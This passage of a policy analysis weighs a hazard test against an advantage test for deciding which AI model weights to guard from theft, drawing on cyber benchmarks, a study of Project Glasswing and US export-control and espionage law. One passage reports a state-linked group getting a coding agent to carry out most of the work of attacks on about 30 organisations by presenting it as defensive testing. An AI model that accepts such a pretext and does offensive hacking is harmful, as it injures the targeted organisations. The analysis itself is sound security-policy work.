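The advantage test depends on how far a country lags behind the frontier, but most of these figures cover the lag of open-weight models. For most countries, the two lags are close enough that the difference is unimportant. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries, in practice the United States and China, control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. Almost any other state would therefore compare a stolen model with the best open-weight model it can download.

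For China, the open-weight lag is closer to an upper limit. Since China can download any public model, its lag behind released American models can't be longer than the open-weight lag on the same tests. It might be shorter if Chinese companies or the Chinese military have better models that they haven't released for download. Products on sale in spring 2026 showed little sign of this. On Epoch AI's index, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, while Qwen 3.6 Plus, which Alibaba offers only through its own servers, scored 149.1. This comparison leaves out any models that outsiders haven't tested.

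American companies hold models back too, which Epoch AI gives as another reason its figure may be too low. A thief inside a developer's network could take an unreleased model, so the gap that matters most for theft is the one between the two countries' best private models. Nobody has published a measurement of that gap.

A rival may also be able to rent access to a model it can't build. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it attributed to the Chinese state, using its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the operators got the model to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive testing, and that it carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The hackers got much of the benefit of a frontier model without having its weights. If they had stolen the weights, they could also have hidden their use from Anthropic and kept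 access permanently.

The lag can also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports Mozilla's September 2026 estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind. The article suggests that the gap could reach nine months as the United States restricts chip rentals and American developers make distillation harder. Under the worked example's assumptions, a nine-month lag would make a stolen released model worth 11.25 points. Measures that slow a rival's own progress therefore give it more reason to steal, although restricting its chips also limits what it can do with a stolen copy.

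### Chips for running the copy

Setting up a copy of a model needn't be difficult. For its test of GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the open weights and ran a one-byte-per-parameter version on cloud servers. It checked its setup by reproducing the Chinese developer's published results on two benchmarks. A thief would face a similar task but have less documentation.

Scale is harder. Suppose that 16 large chips can hold one copy of a model the size of Kimi K3, with some room to work, and that each copy can handle 100 tasks at once (an invented figure). A state with 160 such chips could then run 1,000 tasks at a time, which might be enough for a hacking unit or a weapons laboratory. With 16,000 chips, the number that Liang Wenfeng said Huawei could supply to DeepSeek, it could run 100,000. A victim with a million chips could run more than 6 million, over 60 times as many, even though the two countries'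 models would be equally good.

Theft is still attractive to a state that is short of chips, because training a frontier model takes far more chips than running a few copies. A developer in Liang's position might be able to use the model even if it couldn't build one.

A stolen model can also cost more to run than the rival's own. At advertised prices, one attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to AISI. Prices include profit, so they are a poor guide to the number of chips involved. But if running costs differed by a similar ratio, a state could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for each attempt with Opus. Those extra attempts might be worth more than the theft, but only if the cheaper model sometimes succeeds.

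### Does a stolen model go out of date?

One objection to worrying about theft is that the stolen copy doesn't improve by itself, while the victim's developers keep working. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026, but by mid-September it had fallen to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. Ranks slightly exaggerate the decline because one company can release several models, but it still took only about two months.

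The objection is right about old models. In the worked example, stealing a model that American developers had released four months earlier would give the rival no advantage, since it would already have an equally capable one. Nevo's reply that a superseded model can still cause terrible harm is relevant to the hazard test, but it doesn't answer the objection under the advantage test.

The objection is weaker for a new model, because a thief may need only a few months to gain something that stays useful after the model is outdated. A state could use that time to break into networks and copy secrets that stay valuable for years, or to solve a design problem in a weapon.

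A thief who stays inside a developer's network could also steal each new release. In the example, three thefts in a year, four months apart, would give the rival 30 point-months, about as much as one theft of the unreleased model. A capable thief could also keep improving what it stole, at least for a while. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that techniques applied after the main training run can raise a model's abilities considerably at low cost.

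### Stealing the method instead

The most lasting gain may come from stealing algorithmic insights rather than weights. In their July 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues examine the theft of these insights, which they define as the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Examples include a more efficient model design and a better way of choosing training data.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare stolen weights with stolen insights, which is close to comparing an expiring gain with a lasting one. A state that steals weights has a working model immediately and needs no further research to use it. A stolen insight gives the state nothing to run, but it can apply the idea to each model it trains from then on. The researchers conclude that some insights are "in some respects, more strategically valuable than any single model".

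They illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had stolen the technique before its inventors published it could have made every later language model it trained much more useful, even without stealing a model.

Some of the report's figures allow a rough calculation of what a particular theft would be worth, though the report doesn't make such an estimate itself. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so the same computing power went roughly three times as far each year. Developers have also been increasing the computing power they use to train frontier models about fivefold a year. Together, these trends increase effective computing power fifteenfold a year, which means it doubles about every three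 months.

Suppose a rival steals a method that halves the computing power it needs for training. This in effect doubles its supply of training chips and moves its curve forward by about three months, or nearly 4 points at 15 points a year. That is less than the 5 points from stealing the released model, but it still remains after four months, when the gain from the stolen model has disappeared.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "shelf life" for how long an insight stays valuable, which depends on when a better technique replaces it and when somebody else discovers it independently. Some insights give an advantage for weeks and others perhaps for years. A rival with strong researchers might soon have found a stolen method anyway.

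An insight is also useful only to a state with the chips, data and engineers to act on it, so the value of stolen insights varies more between thieves than the value of stolen weights. China has capable developers but a shortage of advanced chips, so a method that saves computing power would be especially useful to it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, which public reports suggest competed with leading American models on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the computing power. They credit this partly to algorithmic innovations. They don't present it as a case of theft, but it shows how better methods can help a developer with few chips.

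A thief can gain some insight into how developers built a model by examining its weights, but much of the rest is in code, documents and researchers' heads. Participants in RAND's workshop said that some of the most important ideas are simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A developer that applied the advantage test consistently would therefore have to protect far more than the weights. RAND's security levels for insights start from suitable protection for the weights and add restrictions on who may know what.

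## When do the two tests disagree?

The two tests disagree when a stolen model either is dangerous or gives a rival state an advantage, but not both. The table sorts some examples by these two properties.

| | A rival state gains an advantage | No rival state gains an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | A new model that leads the world in hacking; probably many unreleased models | A model whose equal the rival has already built; one whose equal is public; an older model; one that only criminals have stolen |
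| Not dangerous | A model that speeds up chip design | A customer-service model from three years ago |

Under both tests, a new model that leads the world in hacking is worth guarding and an old customer-service model is not. The tests disagree on most of the other examples.

### A dangerous model that others already have

Suppose a rival state steals a model that is good at hacking, but the rival's own developers have already privately built one that is equally good. The theft doesn't matter under the advantage test, because the rival already had the same abilities, but the model is still worth guarding under the hazard test, because criminals and other governments have nothing like it. The hazard test gives less reason to guard it against this rival, which could already do the same harm with its own model or leak the same abilities to others.

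Something close to this happened in the summer of 2026. The Chinese developer Z.ai held back its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks of extra safety testing before releasing it in August (The Straits Times, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*). Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the benchmark that measures how well models turn known software flaws into working attacks. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56. The difference could easily be due to chance.

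During those two weeks, a Chinese spy who stole Mythos Preview would have gained little on this task if Z.ai shared its model with the state, while a criminal gang would have gained much more. On another Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while the previous public model, GLM-5.2, never did.

Once Z.ai published the weights, the gang could download a model of similar skill, so guarding Mythos Preview no longer kept that skill from anyone. When a public model fully matches the stolen one, the two tests therefore lead to the same decision, even though the stolen model is dangerous. The European Union makes this kind of exception for models weaker than a public one.

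But equal scores on one benchmark don't show that a stolen model offers no advantage over a public one. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, The Straits Times reports. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical. If a developer stopped guarding a model because a public one had matched it at writing exploits, a thief might still gain a much better tool for running a whole attack.

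Public models may also improve more slowly at hacking from now on. In November 2026, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive abilities of new models before release, and that Alibaba had released its latest flagship without its weights. If other developers do the same, public models will take longer to match a dangerous American model, so under the hazard test it will be worth guarding for longer. The result of the advantage test would change less for China, because its government might still have access to the unreduced versions. China's draft export ban covers AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure and may also restrict "world-leading" language models, so it appears to draw on both tests.

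### A useful model that isn't dangerous

A stolen model that speeds up chip design but can't help much with weapons or hacking matters only under the advantage test. Even a small improvement might be worth stealing. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that a slightly better model can bring very large rewards where people gain only by beating an opponent, as in some financial trading.

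A model that speeds up AI research is harder to classify, because the thief could use it to build a dangerous one. If the hazard test counts harm from such successors, it covers almost any good research tool. If it doesn't, a developer might leave unguarded the model that would most speed up a thief's work on a dangerous one. A developer could compromise by counting only successors the thief could build within, say, a year, but that cutoff would be arbitrary.

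### Criminals and weak states

When a criminal group steals a dangerous model and keeps it, the theft matters only under the hazard test. Such groups would probably find a use for the model. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British test from March 2026 in which one full attempt to attack a simulated company network cost about £65, although no public model could yet finish the attack.

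Whether a theft by a weak state matters under the advantage test depends on which states the victim counts as rivals. In the invented scores used earlier, the stolen model scored 80, China's best 75 and the best public model 70. A weak state that relies on public models would gain 10 points from the theft, twice as much as China would. If the victim counts that state as a rival, the theft matters. A government that cares only about its race with China would ignore it, because the weak state would have too few chips to threaten the victim's lead. But South Korea, for example, could hardly ignore a theft by North Korea.

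### An older model

Once a rival has caught up with a model, stealing it no longer matters under the advantage test. A developer who applied only that test could then move the retired weights to cheaper, less secure storage.

A model well behind the frontier might still be able to do a lot of damage. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one such model. On The Last Ones, a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. But it completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, so, like Mythos Preview, it could take over a small, weakly defended network once somebody had given it access.

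The hazard test would therefore have given an American developer good reason to guard a retired model about as strong as K3, at least until Moonshot published K3's weights.

### Unreleased models

Developers use and test new models internally before selling them, and may never sell some of them. An unreleased model is likely to be ahead of anything a rival could download or rent, so its theft usually matters under the advantage test. The hazard test may be inconclusive if nobody has measured what the model can do.

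*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that it is unclear whether developers assess internal systems as thoroughly as released ones, and that their safeguards may not match what those systems can do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that it may be especially hard to assess what the most advanced unreleased models can do and how much harm could follow if an adversary stole them. A developer who treats an unevaluated model as dangerous until evaluations show otherwise would guard it under both tests.

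*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that these internal models are a greater security risk than products such as ChatGPT, which get more public attention. According to the article, China's military already uses American open models and would probably use stolen ones too. Stolen models built to automate AI research or produce training data could help Chinese developers build their next generation of models. The developers could also distil a stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones, which would partly get around American limits on chip exports. American officials might know less about the unreleased models than the hackers targeting them do.

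This is mainly an advantage argument, although The Cipher Brief also mentions attacks on American infrastructure. The point about distillation partly answers the objection that a state short of chips couldn't run a stolen model on a large scale. The state would still need chips to train the smaller models, which would probably lose some of the original's abilities.

The argument matters more the longer developers keep their best models to themselves. If they released each one within a few weeks, a thief would gain little by stealing one before its release. Of the 20 interviewees in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected public release. Some interviewees pointed to pressures to release models, including the need to earn money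 from them and a culture of boasting about them.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) suggests that companies may hold back models that speed up AI research to avoid helping their competitors. That would widen the gap between internal and public models and make the internal ones more attractive to steal. Internal models also often have access to a company's weights and security controls, so an intruder who took control of one might be able to use it to reach the others.

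### Advantage and hazard expire differently

Whether the two tests disagree depends on who the thief is, what others already have and how much time has passed. Time matters because rivals, public models and defences all improve.

Let *c* be the score of the stolen model, and suppose for simplicity that the rival doesn't improve it. Let *a*(*t*) be the score of the best model the rival could have had *t* months later without the theft. The advantage is *c* − *a*(*t*), and it ends when *a*(*t*) reaches *c*. Let *d*(*t*) be the score of the strongest model whose attacks the defences can withstand. The hazard ends only when *d*(*t*) reaches *c*.

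If the stolen model is at 80 and the rival is at 75, the advantage lasts four months at the pace assumed earlier. If defences start at 60 and gain half a point a month, the hazard lasts 40 months. If defences don't improve, the hazard never ends, however many better models the rival builds. Publishing an equal model doesn't end the hazard either, because it gives more people the means to attack.

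Pilz and colleagues explain why a country can keep its lead while dangerous abilities spread. The cost of training a model to a given level of performance keeps falling. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Falling costs let more people reach a given level, which the researchers call the access effect. They also let each developer reach a higher level for the same money, which is the performance effect.

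In their model, the biggest spender is the first to build a system with some dangerous ability. A medium-sized company can afford one later, and eventually so can an individual. By then the biggest spender has advanced further and its lead may be as large as ever, but it no longer controls who has the original ability.

The lead can shrink if performance on a task has a ceiling. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model hardly helps and followers catch up. If some kind of attack had a similar ceiling, a thief's advantage would disappear permanently once other countries reached that ceiling, but the attack would still be just as harmful.

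### When defenders have the same tools

So far we have assumed that *d*(*t*) rises regardless of what models anyone has. This is unrealistic for hacking because, as AISI pointed out, defenders can use their own models to find and fix flaws first.

Suppose defenders need *p* months to find flaws, fix them and install the fixes, and can withstand attacks by any model no better than the one they had *p* months ago. Suppose also that their models improve by 1.25 points a month. The table shows how long a stolen model scoring 80 stays dangerous to two groups of defenders.

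| Defenders' best model at the time of the theft | Fixes take 6 months | Fixes take 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's best, scoring 90 | Not dangerous | 4 months |
| The best public model, scoring 70 | 14 months | 20 months |

The same theft could be harmless to one company and dangerous to another for more than a year. These figures make defenders look safer than they are, because an attacker needs only one serious flaw that the defenders failed to close. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that defenders in critical sectors find it difficult to adopt AI tools without standard ways to check their quality, a problem attackers don't have.

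In this situation the hazard test also requires comparing capabilities, but between the thief and its targets rather than between states. The two comparisons give similar results when the thief is a rival state and its targets are companies with access to the victim's best models, but they can give very different results for companies without that access. When Anthropic disabled its two best models in June 2026, the United States was still ahead, but its allies' companies couldn't use those models to find their own flaws.

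Some defences, such as replacing default passwords and installing overdue patches, don't depend on AI models. But Woodward and Rogoyski worry that AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

### What happened when defenders went first

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected American organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own and open-source software. Its terms barred Chinese and Russian companies. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) used this difference in access to estimate the model's effect on cyber defence.

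Mosk compared 13 organisations that had access, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, with 267 Chinese firms. The data cover 177,104 publicly disclosed software flaws from January 2024 to October 2026, nearly all from the international list of such flaws. The main comparison uses the six months before and the six months after the launch.

The method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change in disclosures by firms with access and subtracts the change among firms without it. Mosk estimated

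log(1 + *N*ᵢₜ) = *α*ᵢ + *δ*ₜ + *β* × Accessᵢₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

where *N*ᵢₜ is the number of flaws disclosed in firm *i*'s products in month *t*, and Access equals 1 once the firm has the model and 0 before that. The term *α*ᵢ allows for lasting differences between firms, *δ*ₜ for anything that affected all firms in a given month, and *ε*ᵢₜ for chance. The effect of access is *β*, provided that disclosures by the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same proportional rate.

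The estimate of *β* was 0.784 (standard error 0.206), which means that disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. That is about 36 extra flaws a month per firm, over a baseline of 29 before the launch. The most damaging kinds of flaw rose about two and a half times. Flaws credited to the firms' own teams rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32, which is the most direct sign that the model was finding them.

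Vendors took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. Outside researchers who had specialised in these firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in that software and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese vendors' software. Some of the benefit may therefore have spread to firms without access.

The result held when Mosk left out any one of the 13 organisations, and a pretend launch a year earlier showed no effect. The result was weaker in a comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms, where *β* was 0.339 (standard error 0.199), a rise of about 40%. That comparison had to stop in May, before Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access. The short period may explain much of the difference, because the estimates against Chinese firms were only 0.24 and 0.52 in the first two months.

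It is less clear that the firms became safer. The share of their disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month was 1.4% before the launch and fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. But if disclosures rise by 120% and the number exploited stays the same, the share falls from 1.4% to about 0.6%. This seems to explain most of the fall. Compared with the large non-Chinese firms, there was no significant change in the number of exploited flaws or in the number that attackers were using before disclosure. Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive rather than established. The data rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

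The study has other limits. Anthropic chose the firms, and the Chinese firms are smaller and follow different disclosure rules. The Chinese firms also had Chinese AI models, so the study measures the effect of adding Mythos Preview to other tools, not the total effect of using AI. It doesn't measure whether customers installed the fixes. It also counts only disclosed flaws, which may be a small part of what the firms found. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most still undisclosed, while Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month.

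A thief with Mythos Preview in April could have searched the same software and found some of the undisclosed flaws before the firms fixed them. Before the launch, these firms fixed only 28% of the flaws reported through one large disclosure programme within 90 days of the report. Mythos Preview's lead over public models in hacking was also only a matter of months, so a theft could have deprived defenders of most of the time they needed.

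Mosk concludes that once attackers have comparable models, the relative capabilities of the two sides will decide the race. That is plausible, but the study can't test it because attackers didn't have Mythos Preview, and GLM-5.3 became public only in August, near the end of the study period.

The tests would also disagree about a defensive use of a stolen model that Glasswing suggests. China could have used Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in its own software, which would have given it an advantage it lacked and made some attacks less likely. Under the advantage test, that theft would matter a great deal. Under the hazard test, the defensive use would be welcome, though China could also have used the model to attack.

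### Is biology different?

The argument that a better model protects its owner is much weaker in biology. Pilz and colleagues expected leading developers to use advanced models to find software flaws before weaker models could exploit them. But they warned that even a very capable model of proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. They thought biotechnology might favour attackers so strongly that letting such models spread would be an unacceptable risk, even if defenders had better models. Their 2023 argument was theoretical, and Mosk's evidence concerns only software.

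One practical reason to think they were right is that a company can write a software fix once and send it to every customer over the internet, while a vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics. A better model can shorten only some of that work. For biology, *d*(*t*) depends mostly on things like disease surveillance, stocks of medicine and the capacity to make more. It could stay below *c* for years while the victim's models improved every few months.

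A better model still has some value to biological defenders, since it might identify a new agent sooner or suggest a treatment. But a government can't assume that its lead in AI will cancel the danger from a stolen biological model, though it might hope for that in hacking if its companies patch quickly. Applying the hazard test to biology therefore requires little information about who is ahead, and a model that fell behind the frontier long ago may still need guarding.

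## Which test did earlier controls on technology use?

Governments had to choose between these tests long before AI. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to preserve their military lead by keeping useful technology from the Soviet bloc. It closed in 1994. Two groups that still exist deal with particular weapons instead. The Nuclear Suppliers Group agrees on controls for nuclear material and equipment, and the Australia Group does the same for goods that help make chemical and biological weapons.

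CoCom mainly applied the advantage test, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group mainly apply the hazard test. *The Export Administration Act of 1979* reflects this difference, and the U.S. Congress later amended it to name all three groups.

For its "national security" controls, the Act required the Defense Department to list militarily critical technologies. The list was to emphasise know-how and equipment that "controlled countries", chiefly communist ones, did not have and could not get from outside the United States. The export of these items also had to permit a significant advance in one of those countries' military systems. These criteria are very close to the definition of the advantage test.

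The Act's list for chemical and biological weapons covered anything that would "directly and substantially assist a foreign government or group" in acquiring them. This test did not require comparing the buyer's arsenal with the American one, and "group" included terrorists. Exporters needed a licence for every country except those that had agreed with the United States to control the same goods and other countries the State Department exempted, so they might need one even for a country that was not a rival of the United States.

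The two kinds of control overlapped. Congress named CoCom among the groups through which the State Department should work against the spread of weapons. A country that already has nuclear weapons also keeps an advantage by stopping others from building them, so a control based on danger can also protect a lead.

### The purposes in the 2018 Act

In August 2018, Congress repealed the 1979 Act's general provisions and replaced them with the Export Control Reform Act. The Commerce Department wrote its 2025 rule on AI model weights under the new Act. The new Act's statement of policy is in section 4811 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, and the table matches its main purposes to the two tests.

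| Paragraph | Purpose | Test |
|---|---|---|
| (1)(A) | To restrict items that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security | Mainly advantage |
| (2)(A)(i) | To control items for use in the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction or conventional weapons | Hazard |
| (2)(A)(iii) and (v) | To control items for use in terrorism or in disrupting critical infrastructure | Hazard |
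| (2)(A)(iv) | To control items for use in military programmes that could threaten the United States or its allies | Either |
| (2)(B) | To preserve US "qualitative military superiority" | Advantage |
| (3) | To maintain US leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing | Advantage |

Congress copied the clause on military potential almost word for word from the 1979 Act. The clause mainly expresses the advantage test, because only a country can have military potential in this sense and because a "contribution" implies a comparison with what that country would have had anyway. But it applies to "any other country", not just to rivals. A model that was very good at hacking could satisfy both this clause and the hazard test.

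The clause on military superiority states the advantage test most clearly, because superiority is always relative to someone else. A model that helped a rival design better aircraft engines could reduce that superiority without being dangerous under the hazard test.

The clause on proliferation involves no such comparison. Section 4812 extends the same concern to people by requiring the President to control what Americans do anywhere in the world in relation to nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical or biological weapons. It would cover an American who helped a friendly country build a nuclear bomb, even if the bomb did not change the balance between the United States and its rivals.

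The leadership clause treats US leadership mostly as a reason for restraint in export controls. Under the clause, national security requires the United States to stay ahead, including in "foundational technology that is essential to innovation". But that leadership depends on American companies being competitive in world markets, so officials must make sure that export controls don't damage it.

Section 4812 puts more weight on protection. It requires the President to maintain American technological leadership and prohibit unauthorised transfers of "United States technological advances" to foreigners, particularly where a country may pose a significant threat. Those words could cover a model that speeds up chip design as easily as one that helps make weapons.

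Congress thus wrote both tests into the Act without ranking them. Paragraph (11) of the policy section allows officials to use their powers "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the ten paragraphs before it. Congress probably meant that officials should consider every objective, not that each control must serve them all, since hardly any control could serve purposes as different as fighting terrorism and helping NATO armies work together. But that reading doesn't tell officials what to do when the tests of danger and advantage conflict.

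### When the same goods are available elsewhere

An older part of export control law treats the two tests differently. Under the principle of "foreign availability", the US government may have to lift a control when buyers can get comparable goods from outside the United States.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs most export controls, sets out the procedure in *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. Suppose the bureau refuses, on national security grounds, to let an American company sell a machine tool to China. The company can then submit evidence on four points:

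- China can actually get a comparable tool, either by making it or by buying it from a third country.
- The tool comes from a source outside the United States.
- Its quality is comparable, judged by such things as function, performance and service life.
- China can get enough of them to meet its military needs, so that American sales would add little to its military potential.

The Secretary of Commerce has four months to decide whether the company is right. If it is, the Secretary approves the licence or removes the control, unless the President decides that this would harm national security. The President's override lasts six months. In that time, the government must try to persuade the other supplier's government to cut off the supply. The President can extend the override by up to 12 months if the talks are making progress. If the talks fail, the bureau removes the control.

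These criteria use nearly the same baseline as the advantage test. Quantity would usually be simple to judge for AI models, because a country that has downloaded a model can copy it as often as it likes. Quality would be harder to judge, since two models with equal overall scores can differ greatly at one task.

The Bureau of Industry and Security applies the foreign availability procedure only to items controlled for national security. The 1979 Act put its lists for missiles and for chemical and biological weapons under "foreign policy controls" instead. Even when the Secretary finds that an item is available abroad, the bureau can refuse a licence for a foreign policy reason. Exporters can therefore use the procedure to have a control lifted if it protects a military lead, but not to lift a control on the same item that is meant to prevent the spread of weapons.

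This makes sense under the two tests. Once China can buy the machine tool elsewhere, withholding the American version no longer preserves much of a lead. But another supplier of equipment for making nerve gas might still help a buyer whom the existing supplier would have refused, or make a purchase harder to trace.

But the 1979 Act drew the line less sharply than the regulation does. It also applied the foreign availability test to foreign policy controls, after the President had spent six months trying to get other governments to adopt similar ones. It exempted controls that carried out treaties or other international agreements. That exemption would cover much of the effort against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but Congress may have included it to keep US promises rather than because it thought such weapons were especially dangerous.

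Availability also affected which items went on the list for chemical and biological weapons. An item belonged there only if licensing "would be effective in barring" a buyer from acquiring or improving such weapons. This resembles the hazard test's comparison with the best public model, but officials considered effectiveness when they listed an item, instead of letting any exporter reopen the question by finding a foreign competitor.

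The 2018 Act's policy section has a milder version of the principle. According to paragraph (6), unilateral US controls are generally less effective when an item is widely available abroad, and officials should limit unilateral controls to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests. The paragraph covers controls based on hazard and controls based on advantage, so by itself it doesn't separate the two.

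The procedure may no longer matter much. The text in force in June 2026 still drew its authority from the 1979 Act and provided for consultations with "the former COCOM regime". Its list of controlled countries still included Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which have belonged to NATO since 2004. The procedure is better evidence of how officials once thought about advantage than of how they would treat an AI model now.

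Encryption is the closest precedent for AI models because it is also software that people can copy at almost no cost. In 1996 the President exempted certain encryption products from the foreign availability rules. According to the order, which the U.S. Code reprints, making the facts about foreign products public or letting courts review them would put classified information at risk. The Secretary of Commerce could still consider those facts but no longer had to act on them. A government deciding whether China had matched an American model would have a similar problem if its best evidence came from spying.

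### "As large of a lead as possible"

A government that uses the advantage test must also decide how large an advantage it wants. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States needed a larger one than before. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, described the earlier approach to export controls as a "sliding scale", under which the country needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies. He said this no longer suited the strategic environment, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

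A sliding scale is a floating threshold that rises as American technology improves. If the United States makes tenth-generation chips and wants to stay two generations ahead, it can let a rival buy the eighth generation. When American companies reach the eleventh, it can allow sales of the ninth. Under Sullivan's approach, progress at home doesn't make an older chip safe to sell, because selling it would still make the lead smaller than it could be.

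The same choice affects which stolen models matter. In the invented scores used earlier, the theft cuts the victim's lead from 15 points to 10. A government content with a lead of 10 points could tolerate that, but one that wanted the largest possible lead could not. Neither would have reason to mind the theft of a model that scored 74, just below the rival's own 75, unless the stolen model was better at something important.

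Sullivan was speaking about exports and did not mention model weights, though he included AI among the computing technologies he thought would matter most in the coming decade. He also gave reasons other than keeping a lead. He wanted to stop competitors from using American technologies "against us or their own people", and harm to a rival's own citizens does not count under the advantage test. He praised the sanctions on Russia for forcing it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, and hoped that controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time, which is a more aggressive aim than preventing a rival from gaining something new.

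Sullivan's approach is hard to reconcile with the restraint in the 2018 Act's leadership clause. If American companies lose foreign customers, they have less money for research, and those customers have more reason to buy from suppliers in their own countries. A policy of always widening the lead could therefore shrink it. In the speech, Sullivan addressed this objection only by promising to tailor controls to national security concerns and give industry a chance to comment. After leaving office in 2025, he wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington had long assumed its lead over China would last, and that events had not supported this assumption.

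### Injury or advantage

The Espionage Act of 1917 includes both kinds of reason in a single sentence. It covers people who obtain national defence information with intent or reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or "to the advantage of any foreign nation". The injury phrase is closer to the hazard test, although it counts harm to only one country.

The Supreme Court interpreted the advantage phrase in *Gorin v. United States*. Gorin, a Soviet agent, had paid Salich, a civilian investigator for US Naval Intelligence in California, for the contents of more than fifty reports. Most concerned Japanese activities in the United States, such as the movements of officials and of fishing boats suspected of spying. According to the appeals court's opinion in the case, Salich said he had never passed on anything he thought would harm the country.

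Justice Reed (1941), writing for the Supreme Court, held that the government did not have to prove that the information would be used to injure the United States. The defendants had argued that "advantage" meant an advantage over the United States. Reed replied that the word would then add nothing, because any such advantage would already be an injury. The Act punished obtaining or passing on guarded information "either to our hurt or another's gain".

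The phrase is therefore wider than the advantage test, which counts only gains by a rival. Reed pointed out that the Act made no distinction between friends and enemies, because a foreign government's status might change. The Soviet Union, for example, was an American ally by the end of 1941 and a target of CoCom by the end of the decade. A government that applied the advantage test only to its present rivals would risk leaving out a future one.

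Reed did recognise something like a public baseline. He thought that if Congress or the armed forces had published a report, in all likelihood nobody could reasonably intend to give a foreign government an advantage by passing it on.

Four years later, in *United States v. Heine*, the appeals court judge Hand (1945) noted that the House of Representatives had passed the bill without the advantage phrase, and that adding it had "greatly enlarged its scope". With the phrase included, some defence information could not legally be sent even to an ally, however good the sender's motives. Hand could think of many cases in which information would help another country without injuring the United States, but he found it hard to imagine information that would injure the United States without helping any foreign power. A criminal gang that stole a dangerous AI model and kept it for its own attacks would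 come close to that second case.

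## Which test do US federal texts on AI use?

On 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule that put the weights of some closed AI models under export control and restricted exports of the chips that train such models. The United States had never controlled exports of model weights before, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher & Bartlett's summary, *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025). The Trump administration never enforced the rule and has moved to repeal it, but it remains the most detailed federal attempt to define which weights need protection.

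### Reasons about danger

The bureau relied heavily on an assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that AI models might help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyber operations, help governments abuse human rights through mass surveillance, and enable advanced military and intelligence applications. Weapons and cyber operations are the usual subjects of the hazard test. Surveillance fits that test too, since a government that spies on its own citizens harms them without gaining an advantage over any rival. The military applications could count under either test.

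The Bureau of Industry and Security also cited technological leadership, but mostly as a reason to limit the control, as the 2018 export control Act does. The Bureau reasoned that American developers might need to build large groups of chips abroad, and store their models there, to serve foreign customers well.

The bureau gives one or more official reasons for each control. For the control on model weights, it gave regional stability and anti-terrorism, not national security. The foreign availability procedure therefore didn't cover the weights, and exporters couldn't have used it to get the control lifted for a model that China had already matched. The bureau wrote a different exemption into the control itself.

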